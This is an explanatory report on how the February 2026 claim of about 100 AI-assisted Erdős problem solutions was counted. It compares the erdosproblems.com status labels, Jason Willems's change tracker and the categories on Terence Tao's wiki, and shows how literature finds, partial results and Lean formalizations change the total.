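# How the figure of about 100 AI-assisted Erdős problem solutions was counted

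## What was reported in February 2026?

On 12 February 2026, Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column since October 2025. An Erdős problem is a question posed or popularised by Paul Erdős (1913–1996), a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of them. He worked mainly in number theory, combinatorics (the study of counting and arranging finite collections of things) and graph theory (the study of networks of points and lines). Since the autumn of 2025, people have used his problems as an informal test of what AI can do in mathematics.

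The figure of about 100 is easy to misread because a problem can be listed as solved in several ways, some of which involve no new mathematics.

### The problems and the website

Erdős spent much of his life without a fixed home, travelling from one mathematician to the next with a suitcase. He gave out problems in papers and letters. Most carry no prize, but he offered his own money for some. The prizes started at $10 or $25 and reached thousands of dollars for problems he thought important or hard, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.

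Many Erdős problems can be stated in one line. One is whether every fraction 4/n, with n at least 2, is a sum of three fractions that each have 1 on top. Another, from 1946, is how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians worked on the second problem for nearly 80 years before OpenAI (2026) announced in May 2026 that one of its models had disproved the answer Erdős expected.

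Neither a short statement nor the name "Erdős problem" is much guide to a problem's difficulty, though. Erdős problems vary more in importance than the Millennium Prize Problems, which are a handful of famous questions of similar weight. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cautions that some Erdős problems are central to whole subfields, while others never attracted much attention and were solved with modest effort. In August 2026 Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the main list of the problems, picked out 68 of the 652 open ones that he considered both significant and difficult. Adamczewski and Bloom add in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many of the problems AI had solved by then were obscure, had been forgotten until Bloom's website revived them, and were solved by lightly modifying well-known techniques.

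Bloom, who is now at the University of Manchester, started the list in early 2023 for his own use because he found it hard to keep track of which problems were solved. He put it online as erdosproblems.com, using code that ChatGPT wrote for him, and thought perhaps nobody would visit. Alexeev's *Formalization of Erdős problems* dates the launch to around May 2023, but other mathematicians have put it in early 2024. The site began with a couple of hundred problems and had nearly 1,000 by August 2025, when Bloom added a comment section. By the end of January 2026 it had 1,179, of which 483 (41%) counted as solved, according to *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google DeepMind. Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era* recorded 1,221 problems on 17 October 2026, of which 576 were resolved, meaning proved, disproved or otherwise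 solved.

The figure of 1,179 was the length of the list on a particular date, not the number of problems Erdős posed. Bloom says in the site's FAQ that the collection is incomplete and that he does not intend to complete it. He wants the interesting problems, judged by a "personal and subjective" standard. A problem qualifies if Erdős put it on a published problem list or offered money for it, but a passing "can this be improved?" at the end of a technical lemma usually does not. Bloom has also reworded many statements to make them easier to read, and he includes some questions that other people asked first and Erdős liked and repeated.

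In the FAQ, Bloom warns readers that a problem labelled "open" may already have been solved, and advises them to search the literature before investing serious effort. Erdős scattered his problems over hundreds of papers, and the solutions are just as widely scattered, often in papers that don't mention him. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, Sawhney and Sellke (2025) give a working definition of "open" as roughly meaning that at least one professional mathematician looked online for a published solution and failed to find it. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent time on problem 490, and only later found that it had been solved in a 1976 paper whose title, "On a problem of P. Erdős", didn't identify the problem.

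### The tools

A large language model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, is a program that has been trained on a vast amount of text and writes text in reply to requests. It can look for papers if it is connected to a search engine. It can also write mathematical proofs, which are usually worded confidently even when they are wrong.

Lean is a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check every step of a proof. Writing something in Lean is called formalization, and formalizing a problem's statement is much less work than formalizing its solution. In December 2025, by Alexeev's count, about 240 Erdős problems had statements in Lean and only 17 had solutions. By 17 October 2026, the number with solutions in Lean was 318, according to Willems.

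A successful check in Lean gives very strong assurance that the proof establishes the statement as written, but not that the statement is the one Erdős intended or that nobody had proved it before. Feng and colleagues found both of these harder to settle than whether the proof was correct.

### The passage in Scientific American

Joseph Howlett's article was headlined "Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math? It depends", but a saved copy has a bolder page title, *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* (Howlett, 2026). The article began with an evening in October 2025, when Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing Bloom's site. Problem 339 looked too easy to be open, so Sawhney gave it to ChatGPT, which pointed to a published solution. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then used the same method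 to find solutions to nine more problems. Howlett wrote that activity on the site had "skyrocketed" since.

Howlett wrote that since October, AI had "helped transfer about 100 Erdős problems" to the "solved" column, and described most of this help as "a kind of souped-up literature search". In many other cases, according to the article, language models pieced together existing theorems to form "new or improved solutions", often in dialogue with the mathematicians prompting them. The article also reported that in at least two cases, a model constructed an original, valid proof for a previously unsolved problem with little human input.

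Howlett cites "a webpage started by the mathematician Terence Tao", a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, for the total. The article links to "AI contributions to Erdős problems", a wiki on the code-hosting site GitHub that Tao started and volunteers edit. Scientific American did not list the hundred or so problems or give a rule for counting them.

The missing rule matters more than the missing list, because "helped transfer" can be read narrowly or broadly. It clearly covers a model that finds an old paper. But a reader of the article cannot tell whether it also covers a model that supplied one lemma in an otherwise human argument, only translated a finished human proof into Lean, or settled one half of a two-part question. Sensible people could decide each of these cases differently and arrive at different totals.

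If "the bulk" means more than half, then at least about fifty of the hundred problems had already been solved before anyone gave them to a chatbot, which leaves at most about fifty for everything else. "Many cases" is not a specific number, and it may include problems outside the hundred, since improving the solution to an already solved problem would not increase the number of solved problems.

Howlett does not say which two proofs "at least two" refers to. About two weeks earlier, Feng and colleagues had published a list of eight problems that they classed as fully and autonomously resolved by language models. Judging by the wording, Howlett could have applied a stricter test than they did or could have been cautious.

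Quanta Magazine reports that 111 problems went from "open" to "solved" on Bloom's site during 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, or between five and six a month. About 100 AI-assisted solutions between October and mid-February works out to more than 20 a month, roughly four times as fast. Some of the earlier 111 were also old solutions that somebody had only just noticed, so the "solved" count doesn't measure only new mathematics in either period. AI doesn't account for the whole increase in pace. Alexeev also credits the comment section, which opened in August 2025.

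The full article is fairly restrained. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Howlett that most Erdős problems are individual questions whose solutions need not have broader implications. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said that "every individual result has been vastly overhyped by certain corners of the Internet". Howlett judged that AI was nowhere near solving major open problems. That was reasonable in February, but OpenAI's result on unit distances made it out of date in May.

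### What Semafor made of it

The next morning, the news site Semafor published a three-paragraph summary, *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* (2026). It turned Howlett's sentence about the "solved" column into a statement that AI tools "helped solve around 100 extant problems". The headline went further by dropping "helped".

The two sentences describe different events, although the change looks like ordinary tightening. A problem moves into the "solved" column when someone edits its entry in a database. The edit may follow a new proof, or the discovery that a proof was published in a journal in 1961. In the second case, the problem was solved in 1961 and the maintainers found out in 2025. "Helped solve" fits only the first case, and by Howlett's own account the second was more common.

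Semafor mentioned the literature search but described it as finding existing solutions to "similar problems". Howlett's point was that the solutions were to the exact problems on the list. If they had been only to similar ones, someone would still have had to do some mathematics to solve the listed problems, and "helped solve" would have been more accurate. Semafor also wrote that Erdős "proposed 1,179 conjectures", which confuses the number of problems on Bloom's list with the number Erdős proposed.

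The headline is easier to defend than the sentence below it. Its phrase "tens of unsolved math problems" would be about right if Howlett's "many cases" of recombined theorems amounted to a few dozen new and complete solutions. Whether they did depends on what the wiki's editors recorded.

### The kinds of result

At least five different things can lie behind an entry in a tally of AI-assisted solutions.

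- A literature find is an AI-assisted search that locates an existing published solution. Problem 1043 asks about the shadow that a certain region, defined by a polynomial, casts on a line. It comes from a paper of 1958, and Sawhney and Sellke report that GPT-5, the OpenAI model they used, located the answer in a paper of 1961.
- A rediscovery is a proof that an AI system produces for a problem listed as open, before anyone notices that a person had already solved it. Problem 1089 is an example. Aletheia, the DeepMind system that Feng and colleagues tested, worked out a solution, and human checkers afterwards found the answer in an offhand remark in a paper of 1981.
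- A partial result is correct but settles only a part, a special case or a variant of the problem. Problem 654 contains more than one question, and Aletheia answered one of them.
- A joint solution contains substantial mathematics from both people and AI. For problem 848, GPT-5 contributed a new idea that Sawhney and Sellke combined with earlier suggestions from three commenters on Bloom's site. (Alexeev specifies that this settled the version of the problem about sufficiently large numbers, so a strict counter might file it under partial results.)
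- An autonomous proof is one whose mathematical argument came from AI with little human input, although people may have chosen the problem, clarified it and checked the answer. Tao described problem 728 in January 2026 as solved "more or less autonomously", after some feedback on a first attempt.

These categories are not sharply separated, and even careful writers misclassify results. Howlett credits Gemini with finding the 1981 remark that answers problem 1089, which would make it a literature find. According to Feng and colleagues, Aletheia found a proof and people found the remark. Feng and colleagues saw no signs of copying in the record of Aletheia's reasoning, but they could not rule out that it had learned the old solution during training. An autonomous proof can also become a rediscovery if someone later finds the solution in an earlier paper. For that reason, Feng and colleagues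 call their classification an upper bound on novelty.

Their results show how much the choice of rule matters. They report addressing 13 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. Eight already had solutions in print, and the results on the other five seemed new. Three of those five were partial results, and a fourth, on problem 652, follows immediately from theorems already in the literature. That leaves problem 1051, which they tentatively call an early example of AI resolving a "slightly non-trivial" open Erdős problem on its own.

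## How does the database record that a problem has been solved?

An Erdős problem counts as solved on erdosproblems.com when Bloom turns its entry from red to green. No journal or committee has to approve the solution first. A second record is a text file called problems.yaml in a public GitHub repository. It lists a short status for every problem, such as "open" or "proved", and volunteers help keep it current. The site and the file usually agree, but when they differ, the number of solved problems depends on which one someone counts from.

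### From a comment to a new label

People who have a solution, or have found one in an old paper, normally comment under the problem or email Bloom, the two options he gives in the site's FAQ. Research groups sometimes contact him directly. Feng and colleagues sent him all their results before publishing and expected the site to be up to date by the time their paper appeared.

Other readers can then choose to check the claim. In early November 2025 Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer-service company, posted progress on problem 1102 that he had made without AI. Another commenter, whom Quanta Magazine identified as Terence Tao, replied the same day that the argument had a flaw, and the two discussed it until the critic was satisfied. Readers also check for earlier solutions. On Christmas morning Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted an AI-generated proof for problem 333. A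 few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős himself had published an answer in 1977.

This works when the argument is short and someone competent takes an interest. Bloom told Quanta that he was seeing many more papers of 100 to 200 pages that AI had written and checked, and that no human had read or was going to read. If one of those papers contains a correct solution, the database does not record it.

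Once Bloom accepts a claim, he changes the colour by hand, and he or somebody else edits the file at around the same time. He explained this in February 2026, after Huschenbeth (2026), in *Open Erdös Problems Milestone*, a chat thread among people who write the problems in Lean, had asked which labels should count as open. The status word now comes straight from the file, so that a volunteer's edit changes what visitors read. It does not change the colour. (Bloom calls the file "the wiki" in that thread. Tao's wiki on AI contributions is a different page in the same repository.)

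When Lee (2025) asked in *Tracking update of Erdos problem website (and Erdos 975)* how to notice changes to a problem, Tao replied that the file also records when the problem's status and Lean information last changed, but not when its wording changed. Lee had been formalizing problem 975 when a condition in its statement that had applied to all n was changed to apply only to sufficiently large n. That edit made no mathematical difference, but another might. Within a day, Bloom added a "last edited" line to the site. That line also updates when he edits his commentary, so it can't show whether the problem statement itself has changed.

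A change of status does not record who did the mathematics, and this omission matters most for the figure of about 100. Willems warns that the data can't be used to tell whether a model helped. Someone has to read the comments and papers behind each change to find out.

### What the labels mean

Willems found ten labels in the 17 October 2026 copy of the file. He groups three as resolved and seven as unresolved.

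| Label | Meaning | Problems | Willems's group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | The answer is yes | 336 | Resolved |
| Disproved | The answer is no | 139 | Resolved |
| Solved | Settled in some way other than a proof or disproof | 101 | Resolved |
| Open | No known solution, and no finite computation could supply one | 593 | Unresolved |
| Decidable | Only a finite computation remains, perhaps an impossibly long one | 8 | Unresolved |
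| Falsifiable | Unsettled, but a single counterexample would disprove it | 25 | Unresolved |
| Verifiable | Unsettled, but a single example would prove it | 7 | Unresolved |
| Not provable | No proof from the standard axioms exists | 3 | Unresolved |
| Not disprovable | No disproof from the standard axioms exists | 6 | Unresolved |
| Independent | Neither a proof nor a disproof from the standard axioms exists | 3 | Unresolved |

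The label "open" is narrower than the everyday word. Its full text on the site is that the problem "cannot be resolved with a finite computation", which excludes questions that a computer could settle if the answer went a particular way. For example, one problem asks whether every 4/n is a sum of three fractions with 1 on top. If some n fails, a computer could confirm the failure by checking a finite list of candidates, but if every n works, no amount of trying numbers will prove it, so the problem is called falsifiable. A problem is verifiable if it asks whether some object exists and a single example would settle it.

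Mathematicians have reduced a decidable problem to a finite check, but that check may be impractical. Huschenbeth noticed that problem 580 was decidable but still red on the site, and guessed that the remaining computation was "galactic", meaning far too long for any real computer.

The last three labels concern ZFC, the standard axioms for set theory, on which most of mathematics rests. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a question about infinite sets has no answer that follows from those axioms. Whether such a proof solves the problem is debatable. It closes the matter in one sense, because nobody will ever derive a yes or no from the axioms, but the original question remains unanswered. According to Huschenbeth, the site showed these problems in green. Willems counts them as unresolved.

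Bloom described the status in the file as only ever a summary, "sometimes somewhat arbitrary", of the longer text on the site. He said that for many problems it is a matter of taste when they count as solved. His example was a statement proved for all large integers, with a finite computation still to be done.

The site has many partly answered problems, and it lists some as solved and others as open. Problem 882 asks for the size of the largest set of whole numbers up to n such that, among the sums formed from its subsets, no sum divides another. In December 2025 Bloom listed it as solved. The known results put the size above log₂ n − 1 and below log₂ n plus a term that grows extremely slowly, which determines the answer to leading order but not exactly. Problem 143, which carries a $500 prize, was still listed as open on the same day. It asks whether a certain condition on a set of numbers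 forces the set to be sparse, under two precise definitions of "sparse". Three mathematicians had proved that it does under one of them.

The site also judges AI results case by case. Adamczewski and Bloom note that it marks problem 741 as solved, although the problem remains open under one reading of the word "density". They also note that it still lists problem 12 as open with two of its three parts settled. Each decision is defensible on its own, but applying one strict rule to the whole list would give a somewhat different total from Bloom's.

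### The Lean mark

The file records Lean information separately from a problem's status. A problem can be listed as proved and have nothing in Lean. In October 2026, five of the 318 problems with Lean solutions were still listed as unresolved, because contributors may enter a Lean solution before a human has reviewed it.

In the earliest copy of the file that Willems uses, from September 2025, about 0.9% of the resolved problems (three problems) had a Lean solution. By October 2026 the share was 54.3%. Disproved problems were the most likely to have one (70%), followed by proved problems (54%) and those solved in some other way (33%). That may be because a disproof often consists of a single counterexample, which tends to be easier to write out in full.

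The Lean mark is not a reliable sign of AI involvement, because people also formalize old human proofs, and a solution found in the literature doesn't need a Lean proof.

### Why "open" is provisional

In the FAQ, Bloom warns about old solutions, and every open problem on the site also has a disclaimer that its status "reflects the current belief of the owner of this website".

In the thread that Huschenbeth started, someone recommended the paper by Feng and colleagues, which emphasizes the difference between a problem being listed as open on the site and actually being open. In reply, Yaël Dillies, another participant, fairly summarized the paper as a lot of words to say that "Thomas Bloom doesn't know every single relevant article that has ever been published".

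Bloom and the volunteers sometimes also withdraw the "resolved" status from a problem. Willems found six such cases, three in October 2025 and three in December.

### Counting the changes

Jason Willems's tracker compares successive saved copies of problems.yaml and records which problems changed. The first copy, from September 2025, had 992 problems, of which 352 were resolved. That agrees with *A crowdsourced project to link up erdosproblems.com to the OEIS*, a post on Tao's blog from 31 August 2025, which counted nearly a thousand questions, about a third of them solved.

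The table gives Willems's monthly figures. The last column is a running total that starts from the 352.

| Month | Existing problems marked resolved | Added already resolved | Reversed or removed | Net change | Resolved at end of month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 (part) | 6 | 17 | 0 | +23 | 375 |
| October | 28 | 7 | −3 | +32 | 407 |
| November | 3 | 0 | 0 | +3 | 410 |
| December | 21 | 9 | −3 | +27 | 437 |
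| January 2026 | 28 | 8 | −1 | +35 | 472 |
| February | 8 | 0 | 0 | +8 | 480 |
| March | 8 | 1 | 0 | +9 | 489 |
| April | 22 | 11 | 0 | +33 | 522 |
| May | 19 | 0 | 0 | +19 | 541 |
| June | 3 | 0 | 0 | +3 | 544 |
| July | 12 | 0 | 0 | +12 | 556 |
| August | 5 | 0 | 0 | +5 | 561 |
| September | 14 | 1 | 0 | +15 | 576 |
| October (to the 17th) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 576 |

Taken literally, Howlett's claim about the transfer of some 100 problems since October refers to the second column of the table. That column totals 80 for October to January (28 + 3 + 21 + 28). The whole of February adds eight more, so the total on the day of the article was between 80 and 88.

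These 80 changes are already short of 100, and they include everybody's work. Some of these problems will have changed status because a person proved something or remembered a paper, with no AI involved. Before the surge, there were 111 status changes in 20 months, or about 5.5 a month. If that pace had continued, it would have accounted for about 22 of the 80 changes, leaving 58 to attribute to AI. This is a rough guess and could be off in either direction. The new comment section probably led people to report more solutions of their own, and some people who would have solved problems by hand may have used ChatGPT instead.

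The net change is much closer to Howlett's figure. The number of resolved problems rose by 97 between October and January, made up of 80 status changes plus 24 problems that entered the database already resolved, minus six reversals and one removal. The 24 were mostly additions to the catalogue. As far as the file shows, they were never in the open column, so nobody could have transferred them out of it. Howlett cites Tao's wiki for the figure, not the site's totals, so the match may well be a coincidence.

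The count of 80 may be too low, because Willems's copies of the file are sometimes more than a week apart and he does not estimate what he missed. If Bloom marked a problem resolved and reversed that a few days later, the tracker may not show it, but this does no harm here. However, a problem that was added as open and solved before the next copy would be counted among the 24 when it belongs with the 80. There can't be many of these, but a few would be enough to push the total towards 90.

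Willems also counts repeated changes separately, so a problem that went back and forth could appear twice. This hasn't inflated the figures, since the second column adds up to 177, the same as his count of distinct problems.

Delay is harder to allow for, because the file records when an entry was edited rather than when the problem was solved. Feng and colleagues ran their system in the first nine days of December and published at the end of January, after weeks of checking. In the meantime, other people independently solved some of the same problems. Some of the work the file shows for January was therefore probably done in December. Much of this evens out over four months, but some solutions that people had found by 12 February may not have reached the file until March or later, and Howlett's source could have included them.

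### 483 or 472?

Feng and colleagues give 483 solved problems out of 1,179 at the end of January 2026, while the running total from Willems's figures is 472. The difference of 11 matters here because it is more than a tenth of the number in dispute, about 100.

The most likely explanation is the three labels about axioms, which the site showed in green but Willems counts as unresolved. Twelve problems had those labels in October 2026. If 11 or 12 had them in January, the site's total would have been 483 or 484.

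Huschenbeth's own count from 2 February gives some support to this. He found 685 problems in the file labelled open, falsifiable or verifiable, and about eight more that were decidable. Subtracting those 693 from 1,179 leaves 486, which should be the resolved problems plus those with axiom labels. Subtracting Willems's 472 leaves 14. That is close to 12, and one or two of February's eight status changes may already have been made by then.

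The same correction, adding 12, works less well for August. Epoch AI and Quanta both give 652 unsolved problems out of 1,217, which makes 565 solved. Willems's figures imply 556 solved at the end of July and 561 at the end of August, so the correction gives 568 and 573, which are both too high. The lower figure would fit a count taken in late July, or a few entries whose colour Bloom had not yet changed. The axiom labels probably explain the January gap, but no fixed number converts the file's total into the site's.

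### The pace before and after October 2025

The 80 status changes from October to January average 20 a month, between three and four times the earlier rate of 5.5. Two things changed besides the AI models. One is the length of the list, which was still growing, so for much of the earlier period fewer open problems could change status.

The other is the comment section, which opened only weeks before the first wave of AI-assisted finds. Until then, anyone who recognised a problem from an old paper had to write to Bloom. Afterwards they could post the reference under the problem, where others could see it and argue about it. Bloom told Quanta that this "really let a community build up", and van Doorn said that the collaboration around the site would have been impossible without it. Because the comments and the AI searches arrived almost together, a before-and-after comparison cannot separate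 their effects.

The changes came in bursts rather than at a steady new rate. In November 2025 only three problems changed status, fewer than the old monthly average, although the comment section was open and the models that had done so well in October were still available. One would expect this pattern if people ran a new tool over the whole list, picked up the easy finds and then had to wait for a better tool, though the file alone can't confirm it.

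### The latest totals

By 17 October 2026, 576 problems (47.2% of the list) had been resolved, up from 35.5% in September 2025. The number of unresolved problems barely changed over the same period, going from 640 to 645, because Bloom added problems about as fast as people and AI settled them.

From February to mid-October, 91 existing problems were resolved, or about 11 a month. That is roughly half the pace of the previous four months, and nearly half of the 91 date from April and May. AI solved some much harder problems in this later period, including the unit distance problem, so the lower rate does not show that its progress was slowing.

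The October total is also probably too low. Only one problem, number 547, changed to resolved in the database between 9 September and 17 October. Yet *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that on 6 October OpenAI released preprints on 372 open problems from across mathematics and said it had fully solved 63% of them. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 especially hard Erdős problems in Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark had solutions, many of them from an OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs that month. Someone has to match each of those proofs to a problem and check that it answers the right question before Bloom turns the entry green.

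## What did Terence Tao's wiki count?

Tao's wiki recorded the ways people had used AI on Erdős problems. Its rows included new proofs, searches that turned up old papers, translations of known proofs into Lean, and failed attempts. Tao started the page to track everything AI contributed, large or small, after the literature finds of October 2025 had drawn many people to Bloom's site. The number of solved problems depends on which rows one counts, and can range from 1 to 92 in the same copy of the page.

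### How the page was arranged

In January 2026 the page sorted results into tables by what AI had done. Section 1 listed AI-generated solutions for which nobody had found an earlier human solution. Section 2 listed AI-generated solutions for which someone had since found an earlier one. Other tables covered joint work, literature searches, formalizations, new proofs of problems already solved, and smaller kinds of help.

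Each result also had a coloured mark: green for a full result, yellow for a partial one and red for one that failed. A separate "pending assessment" list held claims the editors had not yet judged.

The meaning of a green mark depended on the table it was in. In Section 1 it meant that AI had produced a complete proof, while among the literature searches it meant that AI had found a complete proof by somebody else. A total of all the green marks therefore includes both new proofs and existing ones.

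The same problem can also appear in several tables, because people often use AI more than once on it. For Problem 728, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got an argument from GPT-5.2 Pro, and Barreto used Aristotle, a tool from the start-up Harmonic, to certify it in Lean. Quanta Magazine recounts that a software engineer, Nat Sothanaphan, then had ChatGPT write the result up as a readable text. Someone who adds up the tables without removing repeats would count this problem three times, as a solution, a formalization and a piece of rewriting.

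Whether a proof belonged in the first or second section depended on how thoroughly people had searched for older work. One forum participant, who goes by KoishiChan, did much of that searching. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), the write-up that came out of Sothanaphan's text, KoishiChan had often found earlier literature for problems that AI was supposed to have solved first. For 728 the search found nothing, though the write-up notes that this can't rule out an earlier solution.

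Later in January, Tao placed a GPT-5.2 proof of Problem 281 in Section 1 and called it "perhaps the most unambiguous instance of such, to date". Then someone followed the references and found that the result follows from a 1936 paper by Harold Davenport and Erdős, combined with a theorem of Rogers. Tao moved the problem to Section 2, noting that the new proof was still rather different from the old one. The move lowered the number of new AI proofs in Section 1 by one but didn't affect the database, where the problem counts as solved either way.

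Problem 728, the most prominent early entry in Section 1, also turned out to have a close precedent. In March 2026 Tao updated an earlier post to say that the methods in the AI proof were very similar to those in a 2014 paper by Carl Pomerance, who had since written a short note showing how they settle the problem. The AI proof was still the first to address the problem explicitly. Whether it should stay in Section 1 depends on whether "an earlier solution" includes a paper that uses the method but does not state the problem.

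### The caveats

According to the warnings on the page, Erdős problems vary in difficulty "by several orders of magnitude", from a core of very hard problems to a "long tail" that hardly anyone has explored. Many problems in the tail suit current AI tools. It is hard to tell in advance which kind a problem is without an expert review of the literature, but a problem that Erdős stated once, with little sign of follow-up, is more likely to be easy.

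This is the main reason the page advises against comparing raw counts. An AI system that has solved ten problems from the tail has a higher count than one that has solved a single problem from the core, but its achievement may well be less impressive. The advice also applies to comparing dates, since a month with many solutions could reflect a better model or just someone running an existing model on untried problems from the list.

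*AI and Math State of the Art* (2026), a set of briefing slides from June, points out that the wiki was also explicitly not a benchmark. A benchmark gives every system the same problems under the same conditions and records the failures. For the wiki, people chose their own problems and decided what to report. The page included some failures, but nobody knows the total number of attempts, so the tables can't be used to calculate a success rate.

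The rows are also hard to add up because AI contributed to the solutions in different ways. In January, Tao used examples from the wiki to describe a trade-off between how much of a solution came from AI and how difficult or novel the solution was. The fully autonomous solutions were short and mostly followed a standard technique. Modifications of existing solutions came next, such as those that turned a partial result into a full one. In more complex collaborations, AI supplied key calculations or steps, and the results were moderately complicated and new. At the far end, people wrote difficult research papers mostly by traditional means, with AI helping on code, numerical work, references or pictures.

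If Tao was right about this, the rows with the most AI in them had the least mathematics in them, and the reverse. A total that gives one point to each says little about either. (The trade-off was a description of January 2026. OpenAI's counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, four months later, was both autonomous and important.)

After people quoted parts of his posts about problem 728 out of context, Tao added a line directing readers to the caveats on the wiki.

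### A recount of the January copy

The last entry in one saved copy of the page is dated 8 January 2026, five weeks before Howlett's article. The table below gives a first count of the distinct problems in that copy. Each line's total includes the lines above it, and a problem that appears in several of the page's tables is counted only once, in the first line it qualifies for. A row-by-row check might change the totals slightly, because some entries could reasonably go in either of two classes.

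| Results included | Distinct problems | Added at this step | Can the added results turn an open problem into a solved one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated full solutions with no earlier solution known | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| And rediscoveries | 4 | 3 | Yes |
| And joint solutions, with a partial result that AI upgraded to a full one | 6 | 2 | Yes |
| And literature finds | 25 | 19 | Yes |
| And new proofs of solved problems, formalizations and minor AI use | 55 | 30 | Mostly not |
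| And partial results | 92 | 37 | Rarely |

The one problem in the first line is presumably 728, which the write-up describes as the first Erdős problem that people recognised as solved autonomously by AI with no earlier solution known. A result like Barreto and Price's Christmas proof of problem 333 would fit in the second line.

The first four lines all contain results that can move a problem into the "solved" column, including literature finds. So 25 is the fairest count of problems that AI had helped to transfer by 8 January, if "transfer" has its usual meaning. Nineteen of the 25 are literature finds, and Sawhney and Sellke's first batch of ten could account for over half of those.

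The next step adds 30 problems, most of which were already solved, so their status could not change. A new proof of a solved problem leaves it solved, as does a formalization of a proof that mathematicians already accepted. Minor AI use is harder to classify. If a mathematician solves an open problem and asks ChatGPT to draw the figures, the problem goes from open to solved and AI helped in some sense, but the problem would have been solved without the figures.

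The remaining 37 are partial results. These usually leave a problem open, though Bloom sometimes accepts one as enough to close it. According to Howlett, Sawhney and Sellke found partial solutions to 11 further problems in the literature. If the wiki listed them all, that project alone supplied about 21 of the 92 problems.

The wiki's figure of 25 is close enough to the database's numbers to be compatible with them. Willems recorded 52 status changes from October to December 2025, about 35 more than the earlier pace would have produced. The 25 that the wiki credits to AI also include any from the first week of January.

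### Which rule gives about 100?

The January copy predates Howlett's 12 February article by five weeks, so it can't settle which counting rule produced his number, but it does make some rules much less likely than others.

The rule that best fits Howlett's words gave 25. Reaching 100 by mid-February would have required 75 more problems, but the database records only 36 status changes in all of January and February. Even if all 36 came after 8 January and AI deserved credit for every one, the total would be 61. Editors sometimes learn of a result months after Bloom has changed the status, so late additions could raise the total a little, but it would take nearly 40 of them to reach 100.

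The broadest rule gives 92, which is already close to 100. The wiki was still growing, and Feng and colleagues reported results on 13 problems at the end of January. If none of those was already on the page, they alone would bring the count to 105. "About 100" would describe that total fairly, and would fit even better if Howlett counted some days before publication.

The broadest rule gives 92, which matches Howlett's number but is harder to reconcile with his statement that most of the help was literature search. That statement is true of the 25 counted under the narrow rule, but 25 is too low to match his number. Complete literature finds make up only about a fifth of the 92. Literature search could still be the majority if at least 28 of the 37 partial results also came from old papers. Sawhney and Sellke's 11 give some support for this but do not establish it.

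The middle rule, which gave 55, could also explain the figure of about 100. Reaching 100 would have taken about 45 more problems in five weeks, which is a lot, but this rule includes formalizations, and people were producing those quickly by then. Formalizations don't require solving an open problem, so the 36 status changes don't limit their number.

Howlett could also have counted rows instead of problems, or left out some of the tables. The counting rule can't be worked out from the article, and the closeness of 92 to "about 100" is weak evidence at best. Counting the page as it stood in mid-February would narrow the possibilities, but probably not to one, because there are six or more classes of result to include or leave out and several combinations are likely to total about 100.

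VibeMathed, an online catalogue of open problems that AI has helped settle, uses a stricter count. It imported Erdős problems from Tao's wiki in the summer of 2026, taking only full solutions and checking each against its entry on Bloom's site. It counts AI contributions ranging from finding the central argument to building tools that made a material difference, but not finding somebody else's paper. For all of mathematics, including Erdős problems, the catalogue lists 14 results by the end of 2025 and 66 by the end of March 2026. So in both February and March, it would have been wrong to read "AI helped solve about 100 Erdős problems" as meaning about 100 new solutions.

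### Putting known proofs into Lean

Formalization deserves a closer look because it later became the largest category on the wiki, and because it is easy to mistake for solving.

The work usually starts from a proof on paper. Someone writes the theorem in Lean, and a language model tries to write the proof, including the small steps a mathematician would skip. Lean checks each attempt, and the model uses the error messages to revise until the whole proof passes or the person gives up. A successful attempt produces a much more reliable version of something people already believed.

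Some systems instead search in Lean for a proof that nobody has found. The Lean file is then the solution itself, and it can change a problem's status.

By the end of June 2026 the wiki listed 184 problems under formalization. The number of Lean solutions rose from 17 in December 2025 to more than 300 in October 2026, mostly because tools had become good enough for people to formalize proofs that had accumulated over decades. The rise therefore doesn't measure how much easier Erdős problems became to solve.

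Those tools had come far by 26 June 2026, when Boris Alexeev, a mathematician at OpenAI, announced on the Lean community's chat site that he had guided ChatGPT, running OpenAI's new model Sol, to a complete formalization of the counterexample to the unit distance conjecture. It was surprising that the formalization assumed nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics, because the counterexample draws on class field theory, a large body of number theory from the early 20th century that still has no short proofs. Specialists had spent a year formalizing this theory in Lean and had nearly finished the "local" case, one of its two halves, but still had the "global" case to do.

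This formalization was remarkable, but it adds nothing to the count of solved problems, because mathematicians had already checked and accepted the counterexample in May.

The count also depends on the unit. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, describes a system called LeanMarathon that formalized seven theorems in three runs. The theorems came from two papers and concerned four Erdős problems. A press release could truthfully report two papers, four problems or seven theorems, but none of these would be a count of newly solved problems.

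### The final state of the page

By June 2026 the editors had reorganised the wiki. According to the June slides, each entry now had a primary role, which recorded who did the mathematics, and could have secondary roles, which recorded what else AI had done, such as literature search or formalization. More detailed outcome labels now distinguished full solutions from candidate solutions, partial results, incorrect proofs and arguments with major gaps.

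The reorganisation improved the page's descriptions of individual results but did not make the totals easier to use. Jiang and colleagues, whose senior authors include Tao, looked at the page on 4 September 2026 and worked out the counts below. By then it had a notice that it was no longer updated and that its latest data were from 30 June.

| Category | Problems | Rows | What the category meant |
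|---|---|---|---|
| AI standalone | 57 | 61 | No significant human involvement, and no comparable literature known |
| AI alongside literature | 24 | 25 | No significant human involvement, but comparable literature found afterwards |
| AI building on literature | 37 | 38 | No significant human involvement, with comparable literature known beforehand |
| Human–AI collaboration | 116 | 132 | Significant human involvement |
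| Literature search | 77 | 84 | AI-assisted search for earlier or related work |
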